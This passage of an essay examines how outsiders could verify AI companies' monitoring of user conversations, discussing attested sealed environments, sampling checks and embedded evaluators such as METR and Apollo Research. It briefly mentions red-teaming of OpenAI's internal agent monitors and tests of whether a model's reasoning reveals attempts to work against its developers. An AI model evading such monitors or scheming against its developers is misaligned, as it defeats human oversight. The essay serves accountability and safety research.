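Some criteria are too sensitive to put in a Plan. NNSA, for example, wrote its nuclear indicators for Anthropic's staff, but a customer would have to read them before signing a Plan that included them. The two sides could instead sign a hash of hidden criteria. That would stop the company from changing the criteria unnoticed, but the customer would be agreeing to criteria she couldn't read, much as iPhone owners would have done with Apple's list.

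A larger gap is that the Plan covers only the monitor inside the sealed environment. The chatbot has to read the text to answer it, so the company could copy the text from the chatbot and run a second monitor that nobody signed for. To rule that out, the chatbot would have to run in a sealed environment too. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) tested a chat system that decrypts messages only inside such an environment on an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, and found the added delay negligible for larger models. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, describes how the technique could protect users' data and the company's model weights.

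All of this depends on the hardware being secure. Researchers have broken several trusted execution environments. Some of them used physical access to the machine, which an AI company or its cloud provider always has. The customer must also trust the chip's manufacturer not to sign a false report. The manufacturer is therefore another custodian, and a government could pressure it as it could pressure NCMEC.

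### Other technical checks

Several related designs attest to more than the start of a program. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) ties each answer to the model and inputs that produced it, so a company couldn't pass off one classifier's verdict as another's. A fresh hardware attestation for every answer would add a lot of overhead, so the environment creates its own signing key, the hardware attests to that key once, and the environment uses it from then on. *KNOX* (2026) applies attestation to AI agents. It signs the policy that governs an agent's task together with the inputs the policy came from, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy.

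*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an AI auditor inside the sealed environment, where it examines private material and reports its findings without releasing the material. In one case, it found that the source files for supposedly complete software were empty skeletons. This kind of auditor can judge content, which a hash can't, but people have to trust the model's judgment.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has looked for checks that depend less on the chip. Its paper *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that a network cable can carry only so much data, even if the security software fails. Suppose a monitor checks a million conversations a day and returns one yes or no for each, which takes 125 kilobytes. If each conversation is about 5 kilobytes and the cable can carry no more than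 the answers require, a compromised monitor could leak the equivalent of about 25 uncompressed conversations a day.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, also from MIRI, proposes recording a data centre's network traffic and recomputing a random sample on separate machines. Sampling is good at finding widespread cheating. If a company used an undeclared classifier on 1 percent of conversations, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those conversations. If the company used it on only one conversation in 100,000, perhaps to watch a single customer, the chance would be 0.3 percent.

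Companies already use many of the components. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and found commercial technology in production for fifteen. The ratings cover only whether the underlying technology is available, not whether a complete check exists. Major providers still offer very little attested inference, which would let a customer confirm which model had answered. Ansari also found that the ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates. This seriously limits audits, which are partly meant to catch companies that don't cooperate.

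### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Hardware can show which classifier is running, but people still have to judge whether it works well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside the company, because many risks depend on the company's procedures. For example, testing a finished model won't show whether the company monitors every place it uses that model.

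Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. It says it can't make all the evidence public because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the public gets the evaluators' conclusions about evidence it can't see.

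Anthropic had kept more control over an earlier review of its August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own document. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but did neither. Still, readers can't know whether a company with a veto has suppressed other reviews, so Anthropic's later decision to give up its veto was an improvement.

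A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. Three are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The fourth, Goodfire, studies what happens inside AI models and will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The published terms of the agreements vary a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
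| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can remove | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

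Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined. Transluce will also give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management can see material that is not public.

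OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has backed away from Altman's commitment.

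He also quotes a rule about what Apollo Research can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could report it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and gossip, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence least likely to appear in documents.

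### Which monitors the evaluators examine

Some outside reviews have covered monitors. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which two outsiders examined the monitor's code and instructions and gave OpenAI a 61-page report on the monitor's weaknesses. METR (2026) described a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, and later published more detailed findings. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitors by METR. Apollo Research will check whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to work against its developers.

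These exercises concern monitors that watch the AI itself. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". The published terms don't mention the software that flags users' conversations or the staff who decide whether to call the police. METR's access at Anthropic may be broad enough to include monitors that watch users, but the assessments it published in October and November are about other claims.

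So the monitors that intrude most on people's privacy get the least outside examination. This order is understandable because the evaluators the companies invited specialise in the danger of losing control of AI. But the companies still have not disclosed their rules for referring users to the police, which an evaluator could read without seeing any conversations.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

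METR's first major assessment under the new arrangement, on the pace of Anthropic's AI development, shows how much readers may have to take on trust. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speedup came from AI help.

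METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of the redactions. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it had the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

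A reader is in much the same position as someone trying to learn what is on NCMEC's list from the Concentrix audit alone. But the redactions at Anthropic matter more, because judging the redacted evidence was harder than judging whether a picture meets a legal definition. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, and the redactions make it impossible to find out.

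The reasons for secrecy differ too. The law prevents NCMEC from showing its pictures to the public, whereas Anthropic chose what to remove from METR's assessment. Anthropic's reason is good if the evidence would help rivals speed up, because METR was worried about faster development. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Outsiders can't tell which redactions were necessary for safety.

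METR's readers at least know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind it is. A phone owner would have had no warning about a doubtful entry on Apple's secret list.

Apple's rule of requiring two lists could be adapted by having a second evaluator study the same evidence and write down its conclusions before seeing METR's. If the two agreed, readers would have more reason for confidence without learning any of Anthropic's secrets. Anthropic also works with the evaluator SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives them less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR.

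### Whether the evaluators are independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR is too small for the job, and points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

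METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models, which it also uses for its own research, so it has something to lose by offending them. Still, it has publicly contradicted Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. That is fairly good evidence that METR was willing to publish an unwelcome finding. Gyges's point about access is harder to answer, because Amodei compared the arrangement to banking supervision, and a bank can't make its supervisor leave.

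Ajeya Cotra (2026) raises a more basic worry about audits in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that AI companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to verify, and that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on experts' private judgment. Critics could at least dispute Apple's figure of "one in a trillion", but an auditor has much less to check in a statement that a company monitors for serious misuse. A signed Plan would help even without special hardware, because it would specify exactly what the monitor may look for.

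### Using people and hardware together

An evaluator's report also goes out of date. Rein and Kaufman's exercise covered OpenAI's monitor as it existed on 21 July, and OpenAI was already changing it. Remote attestation could help. An evaluator could read the classifier's instructions, test it for false alarms and misses, and publish the measurement of the version it had approved. Customers could then use the measurement to check whether the company was still running that version, and so whether the approval still applied.

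The evaluator could also approve criteria that customers aren't allowed to read, if it were allowed to see them. Customers would have to trust the evaluator, but they would no longer have to trust the company not to change the criteria afterwards.

Companies often need to change monitors quickly, and no evaluator can test a new version within an hour of an attack. An agreement could let the company make an emergency change at once, as long as the new measurement became public and an evaluator reviewed the change within, say, two weeks. The company could then misuse the monitor for a short period, but it couldn't hide that it had made a change.

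A person would still need to check referrals to the police. An evaluator could recheck a sample of these decisions each year, as an independent panel might have done for Apple's reviewers. No company has announced such a recheck. It would probably be more useful to users who aren't business customers than any proof about the software.
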